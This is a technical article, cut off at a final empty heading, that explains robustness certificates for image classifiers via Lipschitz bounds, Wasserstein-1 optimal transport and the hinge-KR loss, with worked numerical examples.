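# Robustness certificates for image classifiers from optimal transport and hinge regularisation

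## Adversarial examples and what a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate for an image classifier proves that no change to a given image smaller than a stated size can alter the predicted class. Researchers began looking for such proofs after discovering in the early 2010s that neural networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately can change their answer when someone adds a pattern of noise too faint to see. One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible, provides a training objective for networks with this limit. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet et al., 2020) combines this objective with a hinge penalty on scores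 that are wrong or only barely right.

The classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the list has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The network turns x into a list of scores F(x), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The prediction changes abruptly at a decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score, but the scores vary continuously, and certificates are based on the scores.

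An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to change a classifier's prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, trace the idea to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues treated evading a classifier as a minimisation problem and solved it for support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

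"Slightly" is usually measured here by the Euclidean or ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ball of radius ε around x contains every picture x + δ whose change δ has length ‖δ‖ at most ε. Papers on CIFAR-10 often quote ε = 36/255, about 0.14. The denominator is 255 because colour values in ordinary digital pictures run from 0 to 255 in whole steps. A change of that size can move one colour value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. Spread evenly over the whole picture, it moves every value by about two-thirds of a step. A radius of 108/255, about 0.42, allows a change of almost two steps in every value.

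### Robustness, attacks and certificates

A classifier is robust at an image x, for a radius ε, if it gives the same prediction for every image within distance ε of x. An attack searches this ball for an adversarial example, which is an image that gets a different prediction. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at x for that radius, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

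A network that withstands one attack can still fail against another. Serrurier and colleagues tested a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, which they had trained adversarially, that is, on pictures already under attack. It classified 98% of unaltered pictures correctly. At radius 2, its accuracy was 91% against a one-step gradient attack, 82% against an iterated version of that attack, and 32% against a third method, due to Carlini and Wagner. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defences in papers accepted at one 2018 machine-learning conference were found to be inadequate soon afterwards.

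A certificate is a radius with a proof that, for a given network and image, no adversarial example lies within that distance of the image. The proof holds however skilled the attacker is. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. Conversely, we can always calculate the exact distance from an image to a linear classifier's boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

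Certification also differs from verification. A certifier takes a network and a picture, and returns a radius. A verifier is also given a radius ε, and either establishes robustness at that radius or returns "unknown"; a complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever robustness fails. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers by zero), so its running time can increase sharply as the network grows. Calling a complete verifier repeatedly to narrow the range of possible ε would also produce a certificate, but would take more computation. Bound propagation and randomised smoothing can also provide guarantees, but a known limit on the network's slope provides one from a single evaluation of the network.

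The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, and a stable prediction can be wrong. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, a certificate at that picture means that it makes the same mistake everywhere in the ball. A classifier that predicts "cat" for every picture has a certificate of infinite radius everywhere. Certifying correctness would require the true label, which is unknown when the classifier is in use. The guarantee also doesn't apply outside the ball, and a modest rotation or change of lighting will usually fall outside it because it alters thousands of pixel values at once.

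### The Lipschitz constant and the two-class certificate

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a differentiable function with a single output, the constant equals the gradient's greatest length, so one can think of it as the steepest slope (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A function is 1-Lipschitz if its constant is at most one.

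With two classes a single score f is enough: its sign gives the class, and the boundary is where f equals zero. Suppose f(x) is positive and the change δ is shorter than f(x)/L. Then

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L‖δ‖ > 0,

so the sign has not flipped. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative scores. The certified radius is therefore |f(x)|/L, and for a 1-Lipschitz network it is simply the size of the score. A score of 0.3 means that the boundary is at least 0.3 away.

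The proof works with any known upper bound on the constant, though a looser bound gives a smaller radius. If the number used is below the true constant, the proof is invalid.

### More than two classes

With several classes, robustness depends on the score margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Suppose a change δ moves the highest score by a and another class's score by b. The first score stays above the second as long as |a| + |b| is smaller than the original gap between them. How large |a| + |b| can be depends on which function has a Lipschitz constant of one.

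If the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz, then a² + b² ≤ ‖δ‖², because a and b are components of the change in that vector. Under that constraint, |a| + |b| is at most √2‖δ‖, which it reaches when |a| = |b| = ‖δ‖/√2. So no change shorter than the margin divided by √2 can alter the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this for a general Lipschitz constant L, where the divisor becomes √2 L, and Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) use the same condition in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that some functions meet the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the divisor without knowing more about the network.

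Suppose instead that each score is 1-Lipschitz on its own, as in the multi-class network of Serrurier and colleagues, which normalises each class's output separately. The constraint then allows one score to fall by ‖δ‖ while the other rises by ‖δ‖. The sum |a| + |b| can therefore reach 2‖δ‖, so the certified radius is half the margin.

A margin of 0.4 thus certifies a radius of 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28 if the score vector is jointly 1-Lipschitz, and 0.4/2 = 0.20 if only the separate scores are. The joint constraint also limits the margin, however, so the joint design does not necessarily certify a larger radius. Suppose a straight boundary separates two classes, and let t be the distance of a picture from that boundary. Separately constrained scores can be t and −t, each with slope one. A joint network has to shrink them to t/√2 and −t/√2, because the vector (t, −t) moves √2 for every unit of t. At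 t = 0.2, the separate design has a margin of 0.4 and the joint design a margin of 0.28. Dividing these by 2 and √2 respectively gives a radius of 0.20 for both. A fair comparison of the two designs therefore uses their certified radii on the same test pictures.

An intermediate design, from *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021), keeps everything before the last layer 1-Lipschitz. In the last layer, which has one row of weights per class, it fixes each row's length to one but leaves its direction free. The gap between two classes then has a Lipschitz constant of at most the distance between their rows. This distance is √2 for perpendicular rows, 2 for opposite rows, and less than √2 for rows that point in similar directions. The certificate is the smallest ratio of gap to distance over all rivals, so the rival that limits it need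 not be the runner-up. The directions are left free because keeping all rows perpendicular would make an update that helps one class disturb all the others, which is a problem when there are a hundred classes.

### Why an ordinary network gets no useful certificate

None of these formulas requires a special network, because every feed-forward network built from the usual layers has a finite Lipschitz constant (attention layers are an exception). Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so the standard approach is to calculate an upper bound from the constants of the individual layers. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, their composition stretches them by at most L₁L₂. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value, and the constant of ReLU is one. The product of the spectral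 norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

This product bound is correct and easy to compute, but for an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, and *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. The product also assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is the direction the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound is also loose because it holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, and so doesn't use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and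 1.

For GoogleNet, an image classifier of the mid-2010s, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a layer-based bound of 9.67 × 10¹², while the largest stretch observed in samples was 0.048. The true constant lies between the two. Sampling can easily miss the steep directions that an attack would find, so the comparison exaggerates how loose the bound is. The bound is still far too large to be useful, because a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than a trillionth.

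For a small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed an upper bound on the slope that was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, whereas an attack needed a median change of 0.97 to fool the network. When they included the bound in the training loss to keep it small relative to the margin, the ratio of the bound to the steepest slope found fell to 1.4, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

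A better bound on the Lipschitz constant does not always help, because the network may really be that steep. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 picture for a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network trained without any constraint. The margin is 10.2 at the picture and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit of distance. Since there is an adversarial example at 0.07, no sound method could certify a larger radius, however well it estimated the constant. The 1-Lipschitz model plotted beside it has a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. It is therefore safe over more than three times the distance with a thirtieth of the margin, and its real boundary may be farther away still. This is a single picture chosen for illustration, but in general the margin alone does not determine the distance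 to the boundary, because multiplying every score by a hundred multiplies the margin by a hundred without moving any boundary.

A large Lipschitz bound does not show whether a network has adversarial examples, although a small one rules them out, as Szegedy and colleagues noted when they computed the first layer-by-layer bounds in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function with the same boundary has tight Lipschitz certificates. An ordinary network does not compute that function, but designers can get closer to it by making every layer 1-Lipschitz from the start, so that the product bound is one, and then training for large margins.

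### Certified and empirical robust accuracy

A certificate applies to one image. To compare classifiers, researchers fix a radius ε and ask what share of images the network classifies both correctly and robustly at that radius. Computing this true robust accuracy requires a complete verifier, which is generally infeasible for a large network, but researchers can bound it on a test set. Certified robust accuracy (CRA), the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least ε, is a lower bound. Empirical robust accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks, is an upper bound, which stronger attacks can only lower. If a network has a CRA of 60% and an empirical robust accuracy of 75%, then 15% of the images withstood the attacks but lack a certificate of at least ε. Each of these may be robust, or it may be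 vulnerable to an attack that was not tried.

A classifier that always predicts "cat" has an infinite certificate for every image, but CRA counts only images that are classified correctly. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its CRA is therefore 10% at every radius.

For a jointly 1-Lipschitz network, CRA at 36/255 is the share of pictures classified correctly with a margin of at least 0.20, and CRA at 108/255 is the share with a margin of at least 0.60. A picture with a margin of 0.4 therefore counts only at the smaller radius, so a CRA figure can't be interpreted without its radius. Singla and colleagues report that an earlier 1-Lipschitz network lost about 30% of its CRA on CIFAR-10 between those two radii.

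## The Wasserstein distance and the classifier its dual problem defines

With two classes, a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius equal to the size of its score, so training should look for a 1-Lipschitz function whose scores are large and have the right sign. Optimal transport poses almost the same problem when it computes the Wasserstein-1 distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' means that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce. If the distributions are the pictures of two classes, the function that produces this difference can serve as a classifier. Its certificates are the largest possible on average, provided that certificates for wrong answers count as negative. But it can misclassify almost half of the pictures even when the classes don't overlap.

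### Transport plans and the Wasserstein-1 distance

Write P₊ for the distribution of pictures in the positive class and P₋ for the negative class, each with a total mass of one. A transport plan π is a rule that pairs the mass of one distribution with the mass of the other: π(x, z) is the amount of mass that travels from x to z. The amounts leaving each x must add up to the mass of P₊ there, and the amounts arriving at each z must add up to the mass of P₋. The cost of a plan is the average distance that the mass travels. The Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

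W(P₊, P₋) = min over π of E[‖x − z‖], where the pair (x, z) follows π.

Four points on a line are enough to show how this works. The positive class has mass 0.4 at 1 and 0.6 at 3. The negative class has mass 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 2. Let a be the mass that travels from 1 to 0, so that the other 0.4 − a at 1 goes to 2. Point 0 still needs 0.6 − a, which must come from 3, and the remaining a at 3 goes to 2. The average distance is

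a + (0.4 − a) + 3(0.6 − a) + a = 2.2 − 2a.

Since a can't exceed 0.4, the optimal plan has a = 0.4 and the distance is 1.4. This plan moves a mass of 0.4 from 1 to 0, 0.4 from 3 to 2, and 0.2 from 3 to 0.

On a line, the Wasserstein distance can also be found by adding up the net mass that has to cross each stretch. Here that is 0.6 between 0 and 1, 0.2 between 1 and 2, and 0.6 between 2 and 3, which again gives 1.4. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) uses this shortcut to check its estimates.

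No such shortcut exists for pictures. With n sample pictures from each class, a plan is an n × n table whose rows and columns each add up to 1/n, and finding the optimal plan is a linear programme. Two CIFAR-10 classes have 5,000 training pictures each, so the table would have 25 million entries. The distance between the samples may also be a poor estimate of the distance between the underlying distributions. In simulations with 250 points from each distribution, Sriperumbudur and colleagues found that the estimate had a large bias in high dimensions. A classifier must also score new pictures, and a table that pairs training pictures can't do this.

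### The Kantorovich-Rubinstein dual

Take any 1-Lipschitz function f and any transport plan. Write E₊[f] and E₋[f] for the mean of f over each class. Because the plan has P₊ on one side and P₋ on the other,

E₊[f] − E₋[f] = E[f(x) − f(z)] ≤ E[‖x − z‖].

So the difference in means is never more than the cost of a plan, whichever function and plan we choose. Kantorovich-Rubinstein (KR) duality is the theorem that the best function closes this gap completely:

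W(P₊, P₋) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E₊[f] − E₋[f].

In the four-point example, f(t) = t has a mean of 2.2 on the positive class and 0.8 on the negative class. The difference, 1.4, equals the cost of the plan above, so both the function and the plan are optimal.

It may seem odd that a problem about moving mass should single out 1-Lipschitz functions. For a general transport cost, the dual problem has two functions, f and g, and maximises E₊[f] + E₋[g] subject to f(x) + g(z) never exceeding the cost of moving mass from x to z. One can think of f as a carrier's charge for collection and g as its charge for delivery, which together mustn't exceed what the customer would pay to move the goods directly. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that one function is enough when the cost is a distance. Given any allowed pair f and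 g, define

h(x) = min over z of (‖x − z‖ − g(z)).

Each expression in the minimum is the distance to a fixed point minus a constant, so it is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality, and so is the minimum h. The constraint on f and g makes h at least f everywhere. Setting z = x shows that h(x) is at most −g(x), so −h is at least g everywhere. Replacing f by h and g by −h therefore never lowers the total, so the search can be limited to single 1-Lipschitz functions. *Training Generative Networks with general Optimal Transport distances* (2019) notes that this form of the dual holds only for the Wasserstein-1 distance. The squared distance, for instance, violates the triangle inequality.

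*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) was the first paper to use a neural network as f. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which produces pictures, and a second network, usually called the discriminator, which compares them with real ones. Arjovsky and colleagues trained the discriminator to maximise its mean score on real pictures minus its mean score on generated ones, and trained the generator to reduce that difference. They preferred the Wasserstein distance because it still varies smoothly when the two distributions don't overlap. For two parallel line segments a distance θ apart, it equals θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original GAN in effect minimises, stays at log 2 until the segments coincide, so it doesn't show which way to move the generated segment.

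"Wasserstein GAN" clips every weight to a small interval, such as −0.01 to 0.01, and calls this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Clipping bounds the Lipschitz constant by some number K that depends on the architecture, so at best the network computes K times the Wasserstein distance.

### How the optimal function behaves between paired points

Let f\* be an optimal function and π\* an optimal plan. The inequality above then becomes an equality, so f\*(x) − f\*(z) and ‖x − z‖ have the same average over the pairs (x, z) in π\*. Since f\*(x) − f\*(z) never exceeds ‖x − z‖, the score f\* must drop by exactly ‖x − z‖ from x to z, except on a set of pairs with zero mass under π\*.

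Along the straight line from z to x, f\* rises by ‖x − z‖ over a distance of ‖x − z‖. Its slope can never exceed one, so it must equal one all the way. Wherever f\* is differentiable on the line, its gradient therefore has length one. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) proved this result in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, and it led them to replace weight clipping with a penalty that pushes the gradient's length towards one.

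The result excludes mass that stays where it is, because a point paired with itself defines no line. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) stresses that the result applies only to points on the lines between optimally paired points, and that f\* need not be differentiable everywhere. Gulrajani and colleagues apply their penalty on lines between randomly paired real and generated pictures, so, as *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out, the trained network does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance. A GAN trained with such a network can still produce good pictures, but a robustness certificate requires a proven bound on the network's slope.

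Both properties matter for robustness because they make certificates exact for some pictures. Suppose a positive picture x has a score of 0.3 and its partner z has a negative score. The score falls by one per unit of distance on the way from x to z, so it reaches zero at a distance of 0.3. By the Lipschitz bound, no boundary point is closer. The certificate at x is therefore the true distance to the boundary.

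### The centred classifier and its mean certifiable robustness

Adding a constant to f\* raises both class means equally, so every shifted copy of f\* is also optimal. The dual problem therefore leaves open where to put the boundary. Serrurier and colleagues centre the function by subtracting the midpoint of the two class means:

f_c(x) = f\*(x) − ½(E₊[f\*] + E₋[f\*]).

The KR classifier predicts the class from the sign of f_c. Its mean score is W/2 on the positive class and −W/2 on the negative class.

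Sriperumbudur and colleagues had already connected the Wasserstein distance W to classification in 2009. They considered the loss −y f(x), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the classifier's score, and weighted it so that the two classes count equally. The lowest value of this loss over all 1-Lipschitz functions f is −W. For a correctly classified image, the loss keeps falling as the score moves further from zero, however large the score already is.

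Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, interpret the same quantity as robustness. Their mean certifiable robustness (MCR) is the average certificate over a class, counted as positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong. They count errors negatively because a wrong answer is worse when its certificate is large. For a 1-Lipschitz function the certificate is |f(x)|, and f(x) has the same sign as y exactly when the classifier is right, so the signed certificate is y f(x).

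The proof that the KR classifier maximises this measure is now short. The MCR is E₊[f] on the positive class and −E₋[f] on the negative class. The total over both classes is

E₊[f] − E₋[f],

which is exactly what the KR dual maximises. No 1-Lipschitz function can have a total above W, and f\* reaches it. Centring changes nothing, because the constant cancels. If the classes are equally likely, the average signed certificate per picture is W/2.

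Béthune and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein classifiers are "optimally robust", but this depends heavily on their measure, the MCR. Since the constant cancels, f\* + 1000 has the same MCR as f_c, although it would put every ordinary picture in the positive class. The large certificates on one class offset equally large errors on the other. The MCR is also linear, so raising a score from 5 to 6 increases it as much as raising one from −0.5 to 0.5, though only the second change corrects an error.

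### Why the classifier makes so many errors

Serrurier and colleagues tried the KR classifier on the two-moons problem, a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane that a curved line easily separates. The scores of the two classes overlapped, and the zero level of the trained function was far from the best boundary, although it did better than guessing. They explain that the objective pushes the two classes' mean scores apart but does nothing to reduce the overlap.

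The same failure occurs in the four-point example, where one can check every step. The optimal plan moves some mass from 3 to 0, so f\* must rise by 3 between 0 and 3. Since its slope is at most one, f\*(t) must equal t plus a constant on the whole interval. The points at 1 and 2 do not change this, although the classes alternate there.

The midpoint of the class means 2.2 and 0.8 is 1.5, so the KR classifier is t − 1.5. It is correct at 0 and 3, but its score has the wrong sign at 1 and 2. The score is −0.5 at 1, where 40% of the positive class lies, and 0.5 at 2, where 40% of the negative class lies. If the classes are equally likely, the error rate is therefore 40%. Moving the threshold can reduce this to 20% at best, because a threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies only the mass at 2, and one between 2 and 3 misclassifies only the mass at 1.

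A 1-Lipschitz function can do much better. One such function rises from −0.5 at 0 to 0.5 at 1, falls to −0.5 at 2 and rises to 0.5 at 3. Its slope is always 1 or −1, and it makes no errors. The table compares the three functions, with certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a small and a large radius.

| Score function | Scores at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Error | Total MCR | CRA at 0.4 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
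| t − 1.5 (KR classifier) | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 40% | 1.4 | 60% | 60% |
| t − 0.5 (a best threshold) | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 20% | 1.4 | 80% | 30% |
| Zigzag | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |

The zigzag has a lower MCR than the KR classifier because all its certificates are 0.5, whereas the KR classifier has certificates of 1.5 on the 60% of the mass that it gets right. For protection at radius 1, the KR classifier is the best possible. Neighbouring points of opposite classes are only 1 apart, so no classifier can be both right and robust at that radius on two neighbours, and 0 and 3 are the set of points with the most mass that avoids this conflict. At radius 0.4 there is no conflict, so giving up correctness on 40% of the mass has no benefit.

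The constraint on the slope does not cause the classifier's errors either. Béthune and colleagues point out that a larger permitted constant only scales up the optimum of the dual, so the classifier would make the same errors. The objective has to change, and Serrurier and colleagues change it by adding a hinge term that penalises scores that are wrong or barely right.

The Wasserstein distance W does limit the margin of a classifier that makes no errors. Sriperumbudur and colleagues consider the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant that gives every training point a score of at least 1 with the right sign, and define its margin as one divided by that constant. They prove that the margin is at most W/2. Dividing the function by its Lipschitz constant gives every point a signed score of at least the margin, so the mean scores of the two classes differ by at least twice the margin.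 In the four-point example, neighbouring scores must differ by at least 2 over a distance of 1, so the constant is 2 and the margin is 0.5, below the limit of 0.7. Dividing this function by 2 gives the zigzag.

However, a large distance doesn't guarantee that the KR classifier is accurate. Béthune and colleagues prove that its error can be arbitrarily close to one half, whatever the threshold, even when the two classes have no point in common. They put n points of one class at 0, 4, 8, ... and n points of the other at 3, 7, 11, ..., all with equal mass. The optimal plan pairs each point of the first class with the point 3 to its right, so W = 3 for every n. If the second class is the positive one, the optimal function must rise by 3 within each pair. It can fall by at most 1 over the gap of 1 before the next pair, so its scores rise by at least 2 from one pair to the next. A single threshold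 can therefore separate the two points in at most two pairs. Each remaining pair lies on one side of the threshold and has one point misclassified, so the error approaches one half as n grows.

At most n + 2 of the 2n points are then classified correctly, so the error is at least ½ − 1/n. (Béthune and colleagues count n + 1, which is correct if the function doesn't fall between pairs. Both bounds tend to ½ as n grows.) With 20 points in each class, the error is at least 45%. Yet points of opposite classes are at least 1 apart, so here too a zigzag would classify every point correctly, with a certificate of at least 0.5.

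## Adding a hinge term to the Wasserstein objective

Serrurier and colleagues add a hinge penalty, a standard loss from support vector machines, to the KR objective. The combined loss is still the dual of a transport problem, but images that are hard to classify can now carry extra mass. If the penalty has enough weight and the classes are far enough apart, the best function makes few or no errors.

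### The loss term by term

Let y be the label, +1 or −1, let p be the share of pictures in the positive class, and write (u)₊ for the larger of u and 0. The hinge-KR loss of a score function f is

L(f) = E₋[f] − E₊[f] + λ E[(m − y f(x))₊],

and training minimises it over 1-Lipschitz functions. The difference E₋[f] − E₊[f] is the KR objective with its sign reversed. In the hinge term, y f(x) is the signed score. The penalty is zero once the signed score reaches the hinge margin m, and below m it equals the shortfall.

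Because the score of a 1-Lipschitz function is a certified radius, m is the radius beyond which the hinge term adds no penalty. The weight λ is the penalty for each unit of shortfall below m, and λ = 0 gives the KR classifier. Serrurier and colleagues state their two-class theorems for m = 1. Their experiments used λ = 50 and m = 1, and also tried m = 2.12 on handwritten digits.

When the two classes are equally common, the loss is the average over all pictures of

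−2 y f(x) + λ (m − y f(x))₊.

Raising an image's signed score by one unit therefore lowers the loss by 2 if the score is above m, and by 2 + λ if it is below. The same increase lowers the loss 1 + λ/2 times as much for an image inside the margin as for one outside it, which is 26 times as much at λ = 50.

Neither term is enough on its own. The KR term has the same slope everywhere, so it rewards an increase in a picture's signed score equally on either side of the boundary. The hinge term is flat beyond the margin, so training on it alone does not reward certified radii larger than m. If m is made so large that it exceeds every signed score, the hinge penalty is m − y f(x) for every picture. With equally common classes, its average is then m − ½(E₊[f] − E₋[f]), and minimising this gives the KR classifier again, with all its errors.

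Serrurier and colleagues found that the hinge-KR loss completely separated the scores of the two crescents on the two-moons problem, where the plain KR classifier had failed. The zero level of the trained function was close to the best boundary, and near the data its other levels roughly matched the distance to that boundary.

The KR term compares class means, so it gives every class the same total weight, however rare, whereas the hinge term weights each class by its frequency. This difference matters little for the eyeglasses task, where 38% of the pictures are positive, but it causes problems when there are many classes.

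### The transport problem behind the loss

The dual of the KR objective moves the mass of one class onto the other. To find the corresponding problem for the hinge-KR loss, start from the quantity that training maximises, which is −L(f):

E₊[f] − E₋[f] − λp E₊[(m − f)₊] − λ(1 − p) E₋[(m + f)₊].

The hinge can be written as a minimum over an amount of extra mass s. For a positive picture with score f,

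−λp (m − f)₊ = min over 0 ≤ s ≤ λp of s(f − m).

If f is above m, the best choice is s = 0 and the minimum is zero. If f is below m, the best choice is s = λp, which gives the hinge penalty. Now let a(x) = 1 + s, so that a(x) lies between 1 and 1 + λp, and define b(z) in the same way for negative pictures, between 1 and 1 + λ(1 − p). The objective becomes the minimum over a and b of

E₊[a f] − E₋[b f] − m(E₊[a] − 1) − m(E₋[b] − 1).

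Training maximises this minimum over f. A duality theorem for convex problems allows the maximum and the minimum to change places, so we can fix a and b and look for the best f. If the reweighted classes have different total masses, adding a large constant to f makes the expression as large as we like, and the minimum over a and b avoids such choices. If both have the same total mass M, the last two terms add up to −2m(M − 1). What remains is the ordinary KR dual for the reweighted classes, and its maximum is the cost of the cheapest transport plan between them. The minimum of the hinge-KR loss is therefore the negative of

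min over π of ∫ (‖x − z‖ − 2m) dπ + 2m,

where π ranges over the plans whose outgoing mass at x is a(x) times the original and whose incoming mass at z is b(z) times the original, within the limits above.

The transport cost per unit of mass is thus the distance it travels minus 2m. Pairs of pictures from opposite classes that are less than 2m apart have a negative cost, so the optimal plan puts as much extra mass on them as the limits allow. These pairs are also the hardest for a classifier to separate. When λ = 0, both limits equal 1, so no extra mass is possible and the problem is the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

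The minimum over s determines which pictures get extra mass. A picture keeps its original mass if its signed score is above m and gets the maximum mass if its score is below m. If its score is exactly m, its mass can be anywhere from the original to the maximum. The optimal function is therefore also optimal for the ordinary KR dual between two reweighted classes, in which badly scored pictures have more weight.

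These constants follow from the loss as written above, with m = 1 in the original. Theorem 2 of Serrurier and colleagues instead adds 2 for each unit of mass where the derivation subtracts 2, and its lower limits are p and 1 − p instead of 1. Their appendix repeats the sign error in its finite-sample version and sets the upper limit at 1 + λ, although equal classes give 1 + λ/2. The theorem is the same in the version published at CVPR in 2021. A later proof in the appendix uses a transport cost of distance minus 2, so these look like slips in the write-up, and the conclusion that the loss is a transport dual still holds.

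### The four-point example with a hinge

In the four-point example, the positive class has mass 0.4 at 1 and 0.6 at 3, and the negative class has mass 0.6 at 0 and 0.4 at 2. The classes are equally common, and the margin m is 0.5, the largest that all four points can reach.

At λ = 0.5, the KR classifier t − 1.5 is still optimal. Its class means differ by 1.4. The pictures at 1 and 2, which make up 40% of the total, each have a signed score of −0.5 and so fall short of the margin by 1. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the objective is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

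The transport problem shows that no function does better. Each point may carry up to 1 + λ/2 = 1.25 times its mass. One plan raises the mass at 1 and at 2 from 0.4 to 0.5, then moves 0.5 from 1 to 0, 0.5 from 3 to 2, and 0.1 from 3 to 0. Mass times distance sums to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3, and the extra 0.1 of mass subtracts 2m × 0.1 = 0.1, so this plan also has a value of 1.2. No function's objective can exceed the value of any plan, so the function and the plan are both optimal.

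The extra mass shortens the total distance here, although there is more to move. Without it, a mass of 0.2 has to move from 3 to 0. The extra mass lets half of that be replaced by two shorter moves, 0.1 from 3 to 2 and 0.1 from 1 to 0.

At λ = 1 the transport plan no longer includes the long move. Above that value, the solution is the zigzag with scores −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which makes no errors. Its objective is 1.0, with no penalty, while the objective of t − 1.5 is 1.4 − 0.4λ. A plan that moves 0.6 from 1 to 0 and 0.6 from 3 to 2 also has a value of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the zigzag is optimal.

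The switch happens at λ = 1 because of the masses. Neighbouring points belong to opposite classes and are 1 apart, so their signed scores can add up to at most 1, and raising the score at 0 means lowering the score at 1 by the same amount. This improves the KR term, because 0 has a mass of 0.6 and 1 has only 0.4. But once the score at 1 is below the margin, its mass is weighted by 1 + λ/2. Lowering that score further then makes the objective worse if 0.4(1 + λ/2) exceeds 0.6, that is, if λ > 1.

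Below λ = 1 the solution is not unique. Shifting t − 1.5 up or down by as much as 1 leaves the loss unchanged, because the penalty falls at one middle point by as much as it rises at the other. The error rate does change, from 40% for t − 1.5 to 20% for t − 0.5. The hinge term measures the total shortfall, not the number of errors.

For any λ above 1, the solution depends only on m. The table gives the certified robust accuracy (CRA) at the same two radii as before.

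| Hinge margin m | Scores at 0, 1, 2, 3 | Error | CRA at 0.4 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | −0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 40% tied | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 40% | 60% | 60% |

At m = 0.25, every point reaches the margin with slack left over. The KR term allocates this slack to the heavier outer points, raising their certificates to 0.75. The hinge term would have the same value if every certificate were 0.25.

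At m = 1, the four points can't all reach the margin. The outer points do, but the middle points end up on the boundary, with a score of 0 and no certificate. A larger λ doesn't help, because moving the middle points away from the boundary would push the heavier outer points below the margin, where they also have weight 1 + λ/2. At m = 1.5, no point exceeds the margin, so the hinge term has the same effect as the KR term, and the KR classifier is optimal again.

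At radius 0.4, m = 0.5 is clearly best, but at radius 1 the settings that misclassify or tie the middle points do better. Changing λ cannot compensate for a margin that doesn't suit the radius.

### What the theorems guarantee

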